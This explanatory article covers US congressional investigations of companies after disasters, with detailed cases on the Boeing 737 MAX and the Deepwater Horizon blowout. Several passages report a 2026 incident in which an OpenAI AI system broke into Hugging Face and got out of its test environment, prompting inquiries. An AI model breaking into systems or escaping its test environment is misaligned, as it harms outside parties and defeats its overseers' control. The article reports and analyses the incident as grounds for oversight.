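# Legislative investigations after industrial disasters and congressional scrutiny of AI companies

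## How a legislature investigates a company

In a legislative investigation, members of a legislature or their staff gather evidence on a subject the legislature could make law about. In the United States, committees of the House of Representatives and the Senate do most of this work. In 1792 the House appointed a committee to find out why a coalition of American Indian tribes had defeated an army under General Arthur St. Clair, and Congress has investigated government departments ever since. Its committees also investigate private companies, often after a disaster. They questioned the oil company BP after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, and the aircraft maker Boeing after two crashes of its 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. In 2026 members of both chambers began questioning OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because one of its AI systems had broken into Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models.

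Any change that a committee's questions cause inside a company comes through other people, such as directors, regulators, prosecutors or the company's own employees. The committee itself has no power to dismiss a chief executive, redesign an aircraft or stop the testing of an AI model. How do these people bring about change, and how could an outsider tell that the committee, rather than the disaster itself, was the cause?

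### From a letter to contempt of Congress

Most investigative work happens out of public view. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for legislators, describes informal contacts and voluntary cooperation as the "unseen but predominant components" of congressional investigations. The handbook deals chiefly with government agencies, but its lessons generally apply to private companies too. Informal contacts can start quickly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to meet the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee in late July 2026, when news of the Hugging Face breach was only days old.

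The mildest formal tool is the oversight letter, a written request by legislators for answers or documents, usually with a deadline. House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions in August 2026 and gave it two weeks. A company may lawfully decline to answer unless a subpoena follows. Many recipients comply at least in part, according to the Congressional Research Service, and legislators prefer voluntary cooperation because it is faster than a legal fight. But the company chooses what to hand over. The Supreme Court observed in 1927 that requests alone often fail, and that volunteered information is "not always accurate or complete".

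A committee may also invite an executive to a hearing, a public session where its members question witnesses. The invitation has no more legal force than the letter. Legislatures elsewhere face the same difficulty. Stan (2026) reported in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* that Altman and Dario Amodei, who heads the rival AI company Anthropic, had decided to skip an Australian Senate inquiry, though Anthropic asked for another date.

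Witnesses often testify under oath. The chair usually opens by defining the subject, and members then take turns asking questions. Unlike a party in a trial, a witness has no right to call or cross-examine other witnesses, and in the House the witness's lawyer may only advise on constitutional rights. Hearings are also not a good way to find facts, because each member has little time and the witness may not know what the committee needs to learn.

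Staff interviews do that job better. Committee lawyers can spend hours with a little-known engineer before the committee decides whom to call to a public hearing. An interview may be voluntary and unsworn. A deposition is more formal. The witness testifies under oath, and the committee usually transcribes or records the testimony. In the 2025–2026 Congress, every standing House committee except Rules may take depositions, as may a smaller set of Senate committees. House rules allow committee lawyers to conduct a deposition without a legislator present and give the two parties equal time. The Congressional Research Service notes that privacy may also make witnesses more candid.

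If cooperation fails, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. A recipient who thinks the order is unlawful generally cannot ask a court to block it in advance. The recipient must refuse, risk punishment and raise the objection then. But if the committee orders a third party, such as a bank, to produce someone's records, that person can go to court first, because they have no chance to refuse.

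Companies have fewer legal protections than the people who work for them. An executive may invoke the Fifth Amendment and decline to give self-incriminating testimony, but a corporation cannot. The privilege does not cover the contents of documents, so a person can use it to withhold a document only if producing it would itself incriminate him, for example by confirming that it exists and that he has it. In 1960 the Supreme Court upheld a subpoena for "all records, correspondence, and memoranda" of an organisation on a given subject, so a company is unlikely to defeat a subpoena by arguing only that it is broad. Committees may also be able to obtain confidential legal advice, because they have long treated respecting attorney-client privilege as optional, although a remark by the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) has made that position a little less secure.

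A committee relies on others to punish a witness who defies its subpoena. Under a statute of 1857, wilful refusal to comply is contempt of Congress, a misdemeanour that carries up to a year in prison. The committee reports the refusal, its chamber in practice votes on it, and the case goes to a federal prosecutor, who belongs to the executive branch and may decline to act. A conviction does not necessarily produce the documents the committee wants, so a chamber can ask a court to order compliance. The Senate authorised such a suit in 2016 against Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of the classified-advertising website Backpage, and a federal court rejected his argument that the First Amendment excused him. Both chambers can also, in principle, arrest a defiant witness themselves, but neither appears to have done so since the 1930s.

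The full chamber can decline to adopt a committee's contempt recommendation. In 1971 a House subcommittee wanted unbroadcast film from a CBS documentary about the Pentagon, and the network's president, Frank Stanton, refused to supply it. The full committee voted 25 to 13 to recommend contempt. After several members warned of the effect on the press, the House sent the matter back to the committee, and CBS kept its film.

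### False answers

Three criminal laws protect the process. A witness who wilfully gives false testimony under oath on a material matter commits perjury, provided enough members are present, normally two in the House and one in the Senate. A second law covers people who have taken no oath. It punishes wilfully false statements in a committee's investigation with up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The Congressional Research Service reads it as extending to interviews with committee staff. The third law makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct an inquiry, for instance by concealing or destroying a document.

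Congress cannot bring any of these prosecutions itself. A committee may refer a case to the Department of Justice, which decides whether to prosecute. The false-statement law applies to inquiries under the authority of a committee or another congressional body, so it probably gives less protection to legislators who write to a company on their own, as members of the minority party usually must.

### Why the majority party controls compulsion

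Each chamber of Congress delegates its power to investigate to committees, which the majority party chairs. Most House chairs can issue a subpoena alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member (the senior member from the other party). In the Senate, only the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can issue one alone, without the ranking member's consent. Other Senate chairs generally need that consent or a committee vote.

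When House Democrats asked for AI executives to testify under oath, Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that minority members cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. That decision lay with the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and Republican committee chairs. The House minority has the right to call its own witnesses, but only once the majority has scheduled a hearing. A statute lets small groups of members on two committees demand information without a subpoena, but only from government agencies. Individual senators have more leverage, since they can delay other business until they get what they want.

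So the sender of a letter matters. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, gave OpenAI until 1 October 2026 to answer 16 questions about the breach. *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) calls this a Republican-led Senate investigation. Hawley's questions have the same legal status as those from House Democrats, and OpenAI could decline to answer either set. But Hawley leads a subcommittee and belongs to the party that could authorise a subpoena, and a company's lawyers will take that into account.

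Party control also affects the final report. Many inquiries produce a majority staff report, written by staff of the party that runs the committee, and the other party may not endorse it. Such a report can rest on excellent documents but use them selectively, so the documents deserve more weight than the report's characterizations of them.

### Committees and other investigators

Several other bodies with different jobs examine the same disaster. An accident investigator, such as the National Transportation Safety Board, is a permanent public body of technical specialists that establishes causes and makes recommendations. It does not punish anyone and cannot force a company to follow its advice. A regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration, can ground an aircraft, refuse to certify a design or impose a fine. Courts decide whether someone broke the law or owes damages, under rules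 of evidence that legislative committees do not have to follow. A presidential commission is a temporary panel whose members the president appoints, often from outside government, and its powers depend on what Congress gives it. The commission that President Obama set up after Deepwater Horizon, for example, had no subpoena power.

A committee's advantage is that it can ask about a wide range of subjects. It needs a legislative purpose, but courts interpret this requirement generously. The subject must be one on which Congress could legislate, and the committee need not know in advance what law, if any, will result. It can therefore examine a company's engineering, bonus scheme and lobbying in a single inquiry. It can also examine how the regulator oversaw the company, which the regulator is badly placed to do itself.

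Congress's power to investigate has two main limits. First, a committee must stay within the subjects its chamber has assigned to it. Hawley's subcommittee, for example, covers disaster management, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Second, Congress may not conduct a trial. The Supreme Court has said that Congress may not expose people merely for the sake of exposure or issue subpoenas to enforce the law. A committee may establish that executives ignored a warning and may publish the warning, but it cannot find them guilty.

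### Police patrols and fire alarms

Committees seldom investigate until after a disaster. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) is the usual starting point for explaining why. It distinguishes two ways of supervising government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress on its own initiative inspects a sample of what agencies do, hoping to find violations and discourage others. The yearly hearings on agency budgets are an example. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine what agencies do, complain, and seek a remedy from the agencies, the courts or Congress itself. Legislators then respond to complaints.

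McCubbins and Schwartz argued that waiting for alarms can be efficient and does not necessarily mean Congress has abandoned its duty. Patrols are costly, and most of what they inspect is in order. People harmed by a decision have a reason to notice it and often know more about it than any legislator. The Congressional Research Service gives an example from 2014, when news organisations and an internal watchdog reported that veterans had died while waiting for treatment at government hospitals. Congress opened bipartisan investigations and passed a law.

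MacDonald and McGrath (2016) point out that committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies, despite a lingering belief that they are unwilling to. They add that a chair can use oversight to look good to constituents and interest groups, and that committees often respond to an alarm or a failure in this way.

The theory is about agencies, so applying it to companies extends it. Congress holds no annual budget hearing for Boeing or OpenAI. If anyone patrols a private firm, it is a regulator, so a committee's attention depends even more on alarms. A disaster is the alarm that is hardest to ignore, because nobody has to search for it, the victims and their families want answers, and the press is already there. It also gives the committee a manageable question, such as why an aircraft crashed or how an AI system got out of its test environment. Employees can raise the alarm too. An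 Associated Press report on the Senate inquiries, carried by ABC News, suggested that legislators were reacting partly to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and said that AI companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety.

Under this pattern, hazards that have not yet hurt anyone and near misses known only inside the company do not prompt an inquiry. The pattern also makes an inquiry's effects hard to measure, because the committee acts just when regulators, courts, customers and shareholders are also demanding changes.

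### Five routes into the firm

There is some evidence that oversight hearings change how government agencies behave, and Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* found that the effect is sizeable. But agencies get their money and legal powers from Congress, and the Senate often has to confirm their heads. Most companies don't depend on Congress like this, so a committee has to influence them less directly, which it can do in five ways.

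A legislative investigation can make a company's internal documents public. These documents record who knew about a hazard and who decided to accept it, and outsiders rarely see them. Once a committee publishes them, as the House committee did in its inquiry into the 737 MAX, regulators can compare the documents with what the company told them at the time. Employees may also learn that colleagues in another department had the same worry. Publication can have these effects even if the committee recommends nothing, but the committee must first obtain the documents. It is therefore important whether the committee requests them by letter or compels the company to produce them by subpoena.

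A hearing can also lead a company to replace its leaders. Only the company's directors or shareholders can remove its chief executive, but a hearing can make it harder for them to keep him, because customers and investors also watch him answer hostile questions for hours. A new chief executive may change the company's priorities or keep them as they were.

New law or regulation is the route that Congress itself controls. It binds every company in an industry, including those that never appeared before a committee, and it stays in force after public attention fades. But passing it is slow, and attempts often fail. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group on AI recommended that the United States spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing the technology and on safeguards, and Congress has done little to follow up, ABC News reported. A regulator that a committee has embarrassed may sometimes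 act sooner, using powers it already has.

A fourth possibility is legal exposure. When a committee publishes testimony and documents, prosecutors and lawyers for the injured get material they might otherwise have spent years trying to obtain. An executive who answers under oath has also committed himself to a version of events. This prospect may make a company more careful, but it may equally make it more guarded, since lawyers usually begin by advising a firm under investigation to write less down. An investigation can also make prosecution harder. A committee may obtain a court order that compels a reluctant witness to testify in exchange for immunity, and prosecutors then cannot use that testimony, or evidence they derive from it, against the witness, except in a case of perjury or contempt.

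Finally, an inquiry can support employees who dissent. Someone who has argued unsuccessfully for a safety measure gains an ally outside the company and perhaps a platform. Managers learn that retaliation may become public. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats asked Altman in October 2026 to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. As members of the minority, they could not compel him to do so, so any protection would have to come from the publicity or from OpenAI's own choice.

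### Telling whether the inquiry was the cause

Companies nearly always change something after a disaster. Attributing a change to the legislative inquiry means showing that the inquiry caused it, rather than the accident, a regulator, a court, the press or the market. No single test settles this, but four checks can separate stronger claims from weaker ones.

The first check is timing, because it is the easiest to apply. If a company made a change before anyone in Congress asked about it, the change needs another explanation. When Hawley's letter arrived, for example, OpenAI replied that it had already investigated the breach and published a detailed report, so his letter did not prompt that report. However, companies can see an inquiry coming, and some may act early to have something to announce. The prospect of a hearing may therefore have contributed to a change made before it, but establishing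 this takes evidence from inside the company.

The more closely a company's change matches a committee's question, the stronger the evidence that the committee prompted it. Stanciuc reported that Hawley called it reckless for OpenAI to continue testing after it had detected the behaviour. If OpenAI adopted a rule that tests must stop in such cases, the match would be fairly close. A general promise to take safety more seriously would be very weak evidence, because it would fit any question from anybody. The strongest evidence would be a change that only the committee could have prompted, because nobody else had found the problem.

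The hardest part of attributing an outcome to an inquiry is ruling out other causes. BP announced its chief executive's departure in July 2010, a few weeks after he testified, but its directors had plenty of other reasons to replace him. Oil had been pouring into the Gulf of Mexico for nearly three months, and the company had at one point lost about half its market value. A comparison can help, such as a firm that had a similar accident and no inquiry, or a demand that came from the committee alone. Disasters are rare and differ from one another, so there is often no good comparison, and the most one can conclude is that the inquiry may have contributed.

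The remaining check is whether the change lasted. A company can create a safety committee in a week, while legislators are paying attention, and then neglect it over the next two years. The change has lasted if engineers still report hazards, and managers still act on them, when nobody in Washington is asking. Someone has to go back later to find out, because the company's announcement can't show this.

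### The events compared

- **20 April 2010:** An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig kills 11 workers and begins a vast oil spill.
- **17 June 2010:** BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, testifies before a House subcommittee.
- **29 October 2018:** A Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board.
- **10 March 2019:** A second 737 MAX crashes in Ethiopia, killing all 157 on board.
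- **16 September 2020:** Majority staff of the House transportation committee publish their final report on the aircraft.
- **16 May 2023:** Altman testifies before a Senate subcommittee on the regulation of AI.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that one of its AI systems broke into Hugging Face.
- **10 August 2026:** House Democrats publish their questions to OpenAI and call for hearings.
- **10 September 2026:** Hawley opens his Senate investigation of OpenAI.

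## The House investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the newest version of an airliner that US regulators first approved in 1967. Its engines are larger than those of the previous model and sit in a different position, making the aircraft less stable in some flight conditions. Boeing compensated with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS read only one of the two sensors that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018 that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off. On 10 March 2019 a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight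 from Addis Ababa, which crashed six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and most pilots learned of it only after the first crash.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, and the House Transportation Committee opened an investigation the same month. The investigation's main product was the committee's 238-page final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

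### Eighteen months of requests

The committee's chair, the Democrat Peter DeFazio, first threatened to subpoena Boeing and the FAA if necessary, as Jordan reported in *House Transportation Committee chairman threatens to subpoena Boeing, FAA communication*. On 1 April 2019, he instead sent written requests for records. Six weeks later Boeing had not supplied any documents, and DeFazio told a hearing that he hoped it would supply them voluntarily. Sludge's opinion article *Trump’s FAA Is Captured by Boeing and Only Ted Cruz Is Outraged* (2019) called his response meek and asked why he did not use his subpoena power.

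The documents then arrived, and by October DeFazio was describing Boeing as cooperative. The committee eventually received an estimated 600,000 pages, nearly 550,000 of them from Boeing and about 42,000 from the FAA. The Department of Transportation, which handled the FAA's reply, said in June 2019 that a search for terms related to MCAS and its sensors had turned up 592,915 emails. The department later suggested that the committee narrow its request to 13 searches of 27 officials' records. When the final report came out, the committee still did not know which of those searches the department had carried out. Boeing handed over far more than the FAA, even though Congress has more power over agencies than over companies. But page counts are weak evidence of completeness, because a company can hide an important email among thousands of trivial ones.

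Interviews took longer to arrange. In September 2019 DeFazio and Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee, asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, to make several employees available. They made the request as a courtesy, without a subpoena, according to HeraldNet's *House leaders want to talk to employees who worked on 737 MAX*. They also made the request public, and Boeing said it was "deeply disappointed" that the committee had released private correspondence, as Daily Maverick reported in *House investigators want to talk to Boeing workers about 737 Max* (2019). The committee then had to wait because the Justice Department wanted to speak to Boeing's employees first. In May 2020, more than a year into the inquiry, committee staff finally interviewed the two managers who had led the MAX programme.

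The House Transportation Committee held five hearings, sent 23 oversight letters (12 of them requests for records) and conducted about two dozen official interviews. Whistleblowers volunteered some of the evidence. The committee's summary of its methods mentions no subpoena, so the rest seems to have come by request, from organisations that knew DeFazio could compel them to provide it.

### Five themes and the documents behind them

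The final report sorts its findings under five themes, and each rests on at least one internal record that a reader can weigh separately.

The first issue is production pressure. Boeing was losing ground to a new Airbus model, the A320neo, and chose to revise the 737 for roughly $3 billion instead of designing a new aircraft for about $10 billion, by one industry analyst's estimate. A July 2012 presentation recorded that Boeing had cut 2,000 hours from regression testing (checks that changes have not broken something that used to work) of the aircraft's electronics. Boeing also considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours of work on an engineering simulator. The presentation shows that managers cut testing to save money, but not that the missing hours would have exposed the fault in MCAS.

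Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines is better evidence of how money affected MCAS. In 2011, Boeing promised to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required pilots of the older 737 to train in a simulator before flying the new one. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Any new feature that might require simulator training therefore threatened the business case, and Boeing's employees recognised early on that MCAS was one.

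The faulty design assumptions described in the report concern how MCAS could fail and how pilots would respond. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues by email whether the system was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". Boeing nevertheless delivered the aircraft with MCAS dependent on one sensor. In March 2016 managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail surface much further at low speed, and Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis. After a test flight that June, another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, but added that a pilot could end up fighting the system, which is close to what happened in both crashes.

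The House Transportation Committee relied most heavily on a November 2012 simulator session when it accused Boeing of concealment. In that session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond to this condition within four seconds. Boeing's engineers repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, airlines or pilots about the finding, and Boeing replied that no rule required it to share those documents.

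Boeing was also slow to disclose a defective warning light. The light was meant to alert pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it was inoperative on more than 80 percent of MAX aircraft. Boeing discovered the defect in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and had delivered about 200 aircraft with it when the Lion Air crash occurred.

These records prove that Boeing had the information and did not pass it on. Whether "concealment" is the right word depends on Boeing's motive, and the best evidence of that is a set of minutes from June 2013. Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", so they agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system. Although the minutes do not mention danger, and MCAS was weaker in 2013 than the version that later flew, they show that employees chose the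 description to avoid scrutiny.

One person who agreed to that plan was supposed to be acting for the FAA. Under delegated certification, the FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees, called authorised representatives, check on its behalf that designs comply with the rules. The report's fourth theme is that these representatives have conflicting loyalties. A whistleblower gave the committee the results of a survey Boeing conducted of them in November 2016. Of those who responded, 39 percent said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 80 percent of that group said it had happened more than once. Of all respondents, 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

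In the same survey, 97 percent of respondents understood how to report undue pressure, and 90 percent felt comfortable raising it with their managers. The House Transportation Committee included these favourable figures near the end of its report, but its executive summary gives only the unfavourable ones. The committee also counted four cases in which authorised representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests, though it acknowledged that not every case broke FAA rules or guidance.

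The last theme is Boeing's influence over the regulator, and the most telling document is the FAA's own draft survey of safety culture among its aviation safety staff. Forty-nine percent believed that the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43 percent thought it delegated too much to industry. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56 percent said that outside influence was affecting safety. The staff answered in November and December 2019, after months of terrible publicity, which may have darkened their view. But the committee also had evidence from before the publicity, a dispute over lightning protection on the Boeing 787 in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing.

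### Muilenburg's testimony

Boeing wanted its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, to testify after the MAX had returned to service. DeFazio refused to wait, and Muilenburg testified on 30 October 2019, a year and a day after the Lion Air crash, with relatives of the victims in the room. Before questioning began, DeFazio put more than 150 pages of internal Boeing and FAA records into the public record. The senior Republican, Sam Graves, objected because he worried that publishing them might help Chinese manufacturers, but he withdrew his objection.

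Muilenburg apologised to the families. He accepted that Boeing had "made some mistakes on MCAS", according to the House Transportation Committee's transcript, *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). He said the corrected software would compare both sensors, activate only once, and never push harder than a pilot could counter by pulling on the control column. He also said that the original design was a reasonable extension of a system with some 200 million safe flight hours, and that the assumption about how pilots would react was a longstanding industry standard.

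DeFazio responded by displaying a page from Boeing's own documents that described a 10-second pilot reaction as catastrophic, and he asked whether the FAA had known of it. Muilenburg said he could not speak to that document. John Hamilton, the chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, replied that Boeing had looked at the 10-second case but had also tested pilots in the simulator, who typically took four seconds. Hamilton's point was fair, since one slow response does not establish how most pilots behave, but an aircraft must also be safe when pilots react more slowly. DeFazio noted that, according to Indonesia's accident investigators, the Lion Air crew took eight seconds.

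He then showed the 2015 email about the single sensor. Hamilton, who had not received it at the time, offered it as proof that Boeing's engineers raised questions in an open culture. He said the company had followed its process and judged one sensor acceptable. When DeFazio asked why MCAS had not used both sensors from the beginning, Muilenburg said Boeing would have decided differently had it known "everything that we know now".

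That answer was hard to accept because the documents showed that part of what Boeing "now" knew had been in its files since 2012, and that an engineer had asked the crucial question almost three years before the first crash. Without the documents, the hearing would have recorded an apology for an honest mistake that anyone in the industry might have made.

DeFazio followed up in writing, asking what Boeing had learned from the crashes that it had not known before. Boeing again blamed industry-wide assumptions, which had "proved not to be accurate in these accidents". Another member asked whether Boeing had disciplined anyone over the faulty warning light. Boeing said it would consider questions of accountability once the MAX was back in service.

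Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the 2016 redesign of MCAS. In an interview, he told the House Transportation Committee's staff that he had not known then that the system relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him. If his account is true, some of what looks like concealment from the regulator was also a failure to inform the chief project engineer. Keith Leverkuhn, who had run the whole programme, told the staff that he still considered its development a success.

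Muilenburg also told the October hearing that Boeing had set up a permanent safety committee of its board and a new safety organisation, and that all its engineers would now report up to the chief engineer. These changes came from a review by Boeing's own directors and preceded his testimony, so the hearing did not cause them. The wider inquiry, then seven months old, may have added some pressure, but two crashes, a worldwide grounding and several other investigations had also put pressure on Boeing. The board removed Muilenburg that December.

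### Compliant and still unsafe

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA office that supervised Boeing reviewed the certification of MCAS. The review was the agency's first detailed analysis of the system. The draft, dated 8 February 2019, reported no violation of FAA regulations, though it noted that the FAA had accepted certain assumptions Boeing had made. On 1 March, Boeing also told the FAA that there had been no "process violation or non-compliance". Nine days later the Ethiopian aircraft crashed. The FAA never finished the review, and the Department of Transportation refused to give the committee a copy because it was only a draft, so staff had to read it remotely.

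Hamilton's testimony helps explain how a dangerous design could pass. The rules allow a system to depend on a single component if its failure would not be too severe, and severity depends partly on how the pilots respond. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS malfunction and correct it in about four seconds. It therefore did not classify the malfunction as catastrophic, and the lower classification allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. The reasoning was consistent, but the assumption about pilots was weak because most of them did not know that MCAS existed.

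In December 2018, before the second crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

The finding that the aircraft complied with the rules alarmed the House Transportation Committee more than a violation would have. The FAA could have dealt with a violation by enforcing its existing rules, but punishing Boeing over a compliant aircraft would not stop another manufacturer from getting an equally unsafe design approved. The committee concluded that "the current regulatory system is fundamentally flawed", and it used the 10-second test to argue that manufacturers should have to disclose such results. Congress passed a certification law that December.

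The committee had covered certification from the start and continued to blame Boeing, but the remedy changed. An inquiry into who was at fault would have ended with a referral to prosecutors, while Congress could itself correct a flaw in the rules.

The finding of compliance had one clear exception. The FAA did not require the warning light for disagreeing sensors, but once Boeing had included it in the approved design, every MAX had to have a working one. The FAA's acting head confirmed this to DeFazio in July 2019. Boeing had therefore delivered aircraft that did not match their certificate.

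### How far to trust the report

Democratic staff wrote the final report, and the committee's Republicans had given a different account of the crashes at the hearings. Sam Graves, a Republican and a pilot, argued that no accident has a single cause. He wanted the committee to examine training, maintenance and the airlines equally closely, and he pointed out that the Ethiopian crew had never reduced the engines' thrust after take-off. Indonesian investigators had identified nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, and one investigator said the crash would not have happened without all nine. The House report's summary discusses the airlines briefly and defends the pilots' experience. The accident investigators' findings are a better starting point for understanding the full causes of the crashes.

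The parties disagreed less about Boeing's conduct. Sam Graves said that, as a pilot, he would be concerned "in a big way" about equipment he did not know about. Garret Graves, the senior Republican on the aviation subcommittee, called dependence on one sensor "unacceptable". Republican staff had reviewed all the records that DeFazio published in October. So the documents seem reliable, and the partisan part is the judgement based on them, such as the claim that Boeing "knowingly deceived" Lion Air's pilots by giving them a manual that described a working warning light. Readers can check some of these judgements against records printed with the hearings. For others, the report's footnotes cite papers that only the committee holds, including the original email about the 10-second test.

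Little in the report's overall argument was new by September 2020, although Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*, called it the "most scathing account so far". Majority staff had published preliminary findings under the same five headings in March (House Transportation Committee, *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation*, 2020). Specialists had examined many of the technical issues even earlier. In September 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board questioned the assumptions about how pilots react to several alarms at once. Indonesia's accident report and the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel's review of the MAX's certification, were published in October. The final report drew on all of these, and on reporting by the *Seattle Times* and the *New York Times*.

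### What the committee added

The specialists explained how MCAS brought down two aircraft and why the certification process missed the danger. The committee added evidence about what people at Boeing knew, when they knew it and what they risked by disclosing it. It was the first to release the 2013 minutes, according to the House Transportation Committee's *DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA*, and its October 2019 hearing brought the 10-second test to wide attention. Prosecutors may have had the same documents, but the committee made them available to airlines, foreign regulators and the victims' families.

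The committee's interviews produced evidence that no document search would have found, such as Teal's account of what he had not known when he approved the redesign. In December 2019 staff questioned Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety. He was not familiar with the details of the FAA's estimate of 15 further crashes, and he did not know about the 10-second test, although DeFazio had displayed it at a widely reported hearing five weeks earlier. His ignorance did not cause either crash, so an accident investigator would have had little reason to question him, but it mattered to a committee that had to decide whether the FAA could supervise Boeing.

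Publishing the evidence did not ensure that the FAA would act on it. The agency had shown that it could penalise Boeing when it chose to, proposing a $19.68 million fine in March 2020 over untested sensors in a different cockpit system. But when the final report came out, the committee knew of no FAA action against Boeing over the faulty warning light. In November 2021, DeFazio and Larsen were still asking the agency about the light and the 2013 minutes. The FAA's reply did not satisfy them, and in February 2022 they asked the Department of Transportation's inspector general to investigate the agency's inaction, as The Columbian reported in *Lawmakers demand fresh investigation into FAA decision not to penalize Boeing*.

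## Congress and the Deepwater Horizon blowout

On the night of 20 April 2010, a drilling crew was preparing to leave Macondo, an oil well under about 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. BP, which operated the well, leased the Deepwater Horizon rig from Transocean and paid Halliburton to seal the well with cement. The seal failed, and shortly before 10 p.m. gas surged up to the rig and exploded. Eleven of the 126 people on board died. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the sea floor, failed to shut off the well. The rig sank two days later, and oil escaped for 87 days. Courthouse News cites an estimate of 4.9 million barrels spilled. A federal judge later put the total at about 3.19 million, according to CBS News' *Ex-BP exec David Rainey not guilty of lying in oil spill*.

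The House questioned BP while the oil was still flowing, whereas its investigation of Boeing took 18 months. Several committees held hearings, but the House Energy and Commerce Committee did much of the detailed work on causes. Democrat Henry Waxman chaired the committee, and fellow Democrat Bart Stupak led its investigations subcommittee.

### Five weeks of evidence

Ten days after the explosion, the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2010) asked BP for documents on the causes of the accident, workers' complaints to the company's ombudsman, and testimony at a hearing on 12 May. By that date the committee had more than 100,000 pages of documents.

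Executives of BP, Transocean, Halliburton and Cameron, which made the blowout preventer, testified on 12 May. Michael Burgess, a senior Republican on the subcommittee, later complained that he "didn't get a bit of information that day" from them. The most useful evidence came from Waxman's opening statement, which drew on documents and private staff briefings. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon Gulf Coast Oil Spill* (2013), the printed record of the hearing, shows how much his staff already knew.

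Waxman focused on the negative pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside a newly cemented well and watches for leaks into it. On the afternoon of 20 April, the crew measured 1,400 pounds per square inch in the drill pipe and zero in two other lines to the blowout preventer, although all three readings should have matched. James Dupree, BP's senior vice president for the Gulf, told committee staff two days before the hearing that this result was unsatisfactory and could mean that gas was entering the well. The next day BP's lawyers gave the committee a different account, saying that further tests had followed and that company officials had decided it was safe to continue at 8 p.m. on 20 April, less than two hours before the rig exploded.

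The staff had also compared the companies' accounts. Transocean said it had no reason to think the blowout preventer was faulty, but Cameron told the committee that the device had a leak in a crucial hydraulic system and that one of its rams, which close off the well, had the wrong configuration.

On 25 May, Waxman and Stupak circulated a memo, republished as *House Energy & Commerce Committee BP Investigation* (2010), that described three more warnings in the hour before the explosion. The first came 51 minutes before the blast, when more fluid began flowing out of the well than the crew was pumping in. Two days later, Waxman (2010) asked BP for its records on three choices about the well that had come up in press reports. The committee also asked the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an accident investigator, to look into the causes, and the CSB (2010) replied on 18 June. By then, committee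 staff had spent more than 50 hours in briefings with companies, officials and academics.

### The letter of 14 June

Three days before BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, was due to testify, the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2010) sent him a 14-page letter about five decisions BP had made on the Macondo well. The well was 43 days behind schedule, and the rig alone cost BP about $500,000 a day. Representatives Henry Waxman and Bart Stupak, who signed the letter, argued that each decision had saved time or money and made a blowout more likely.

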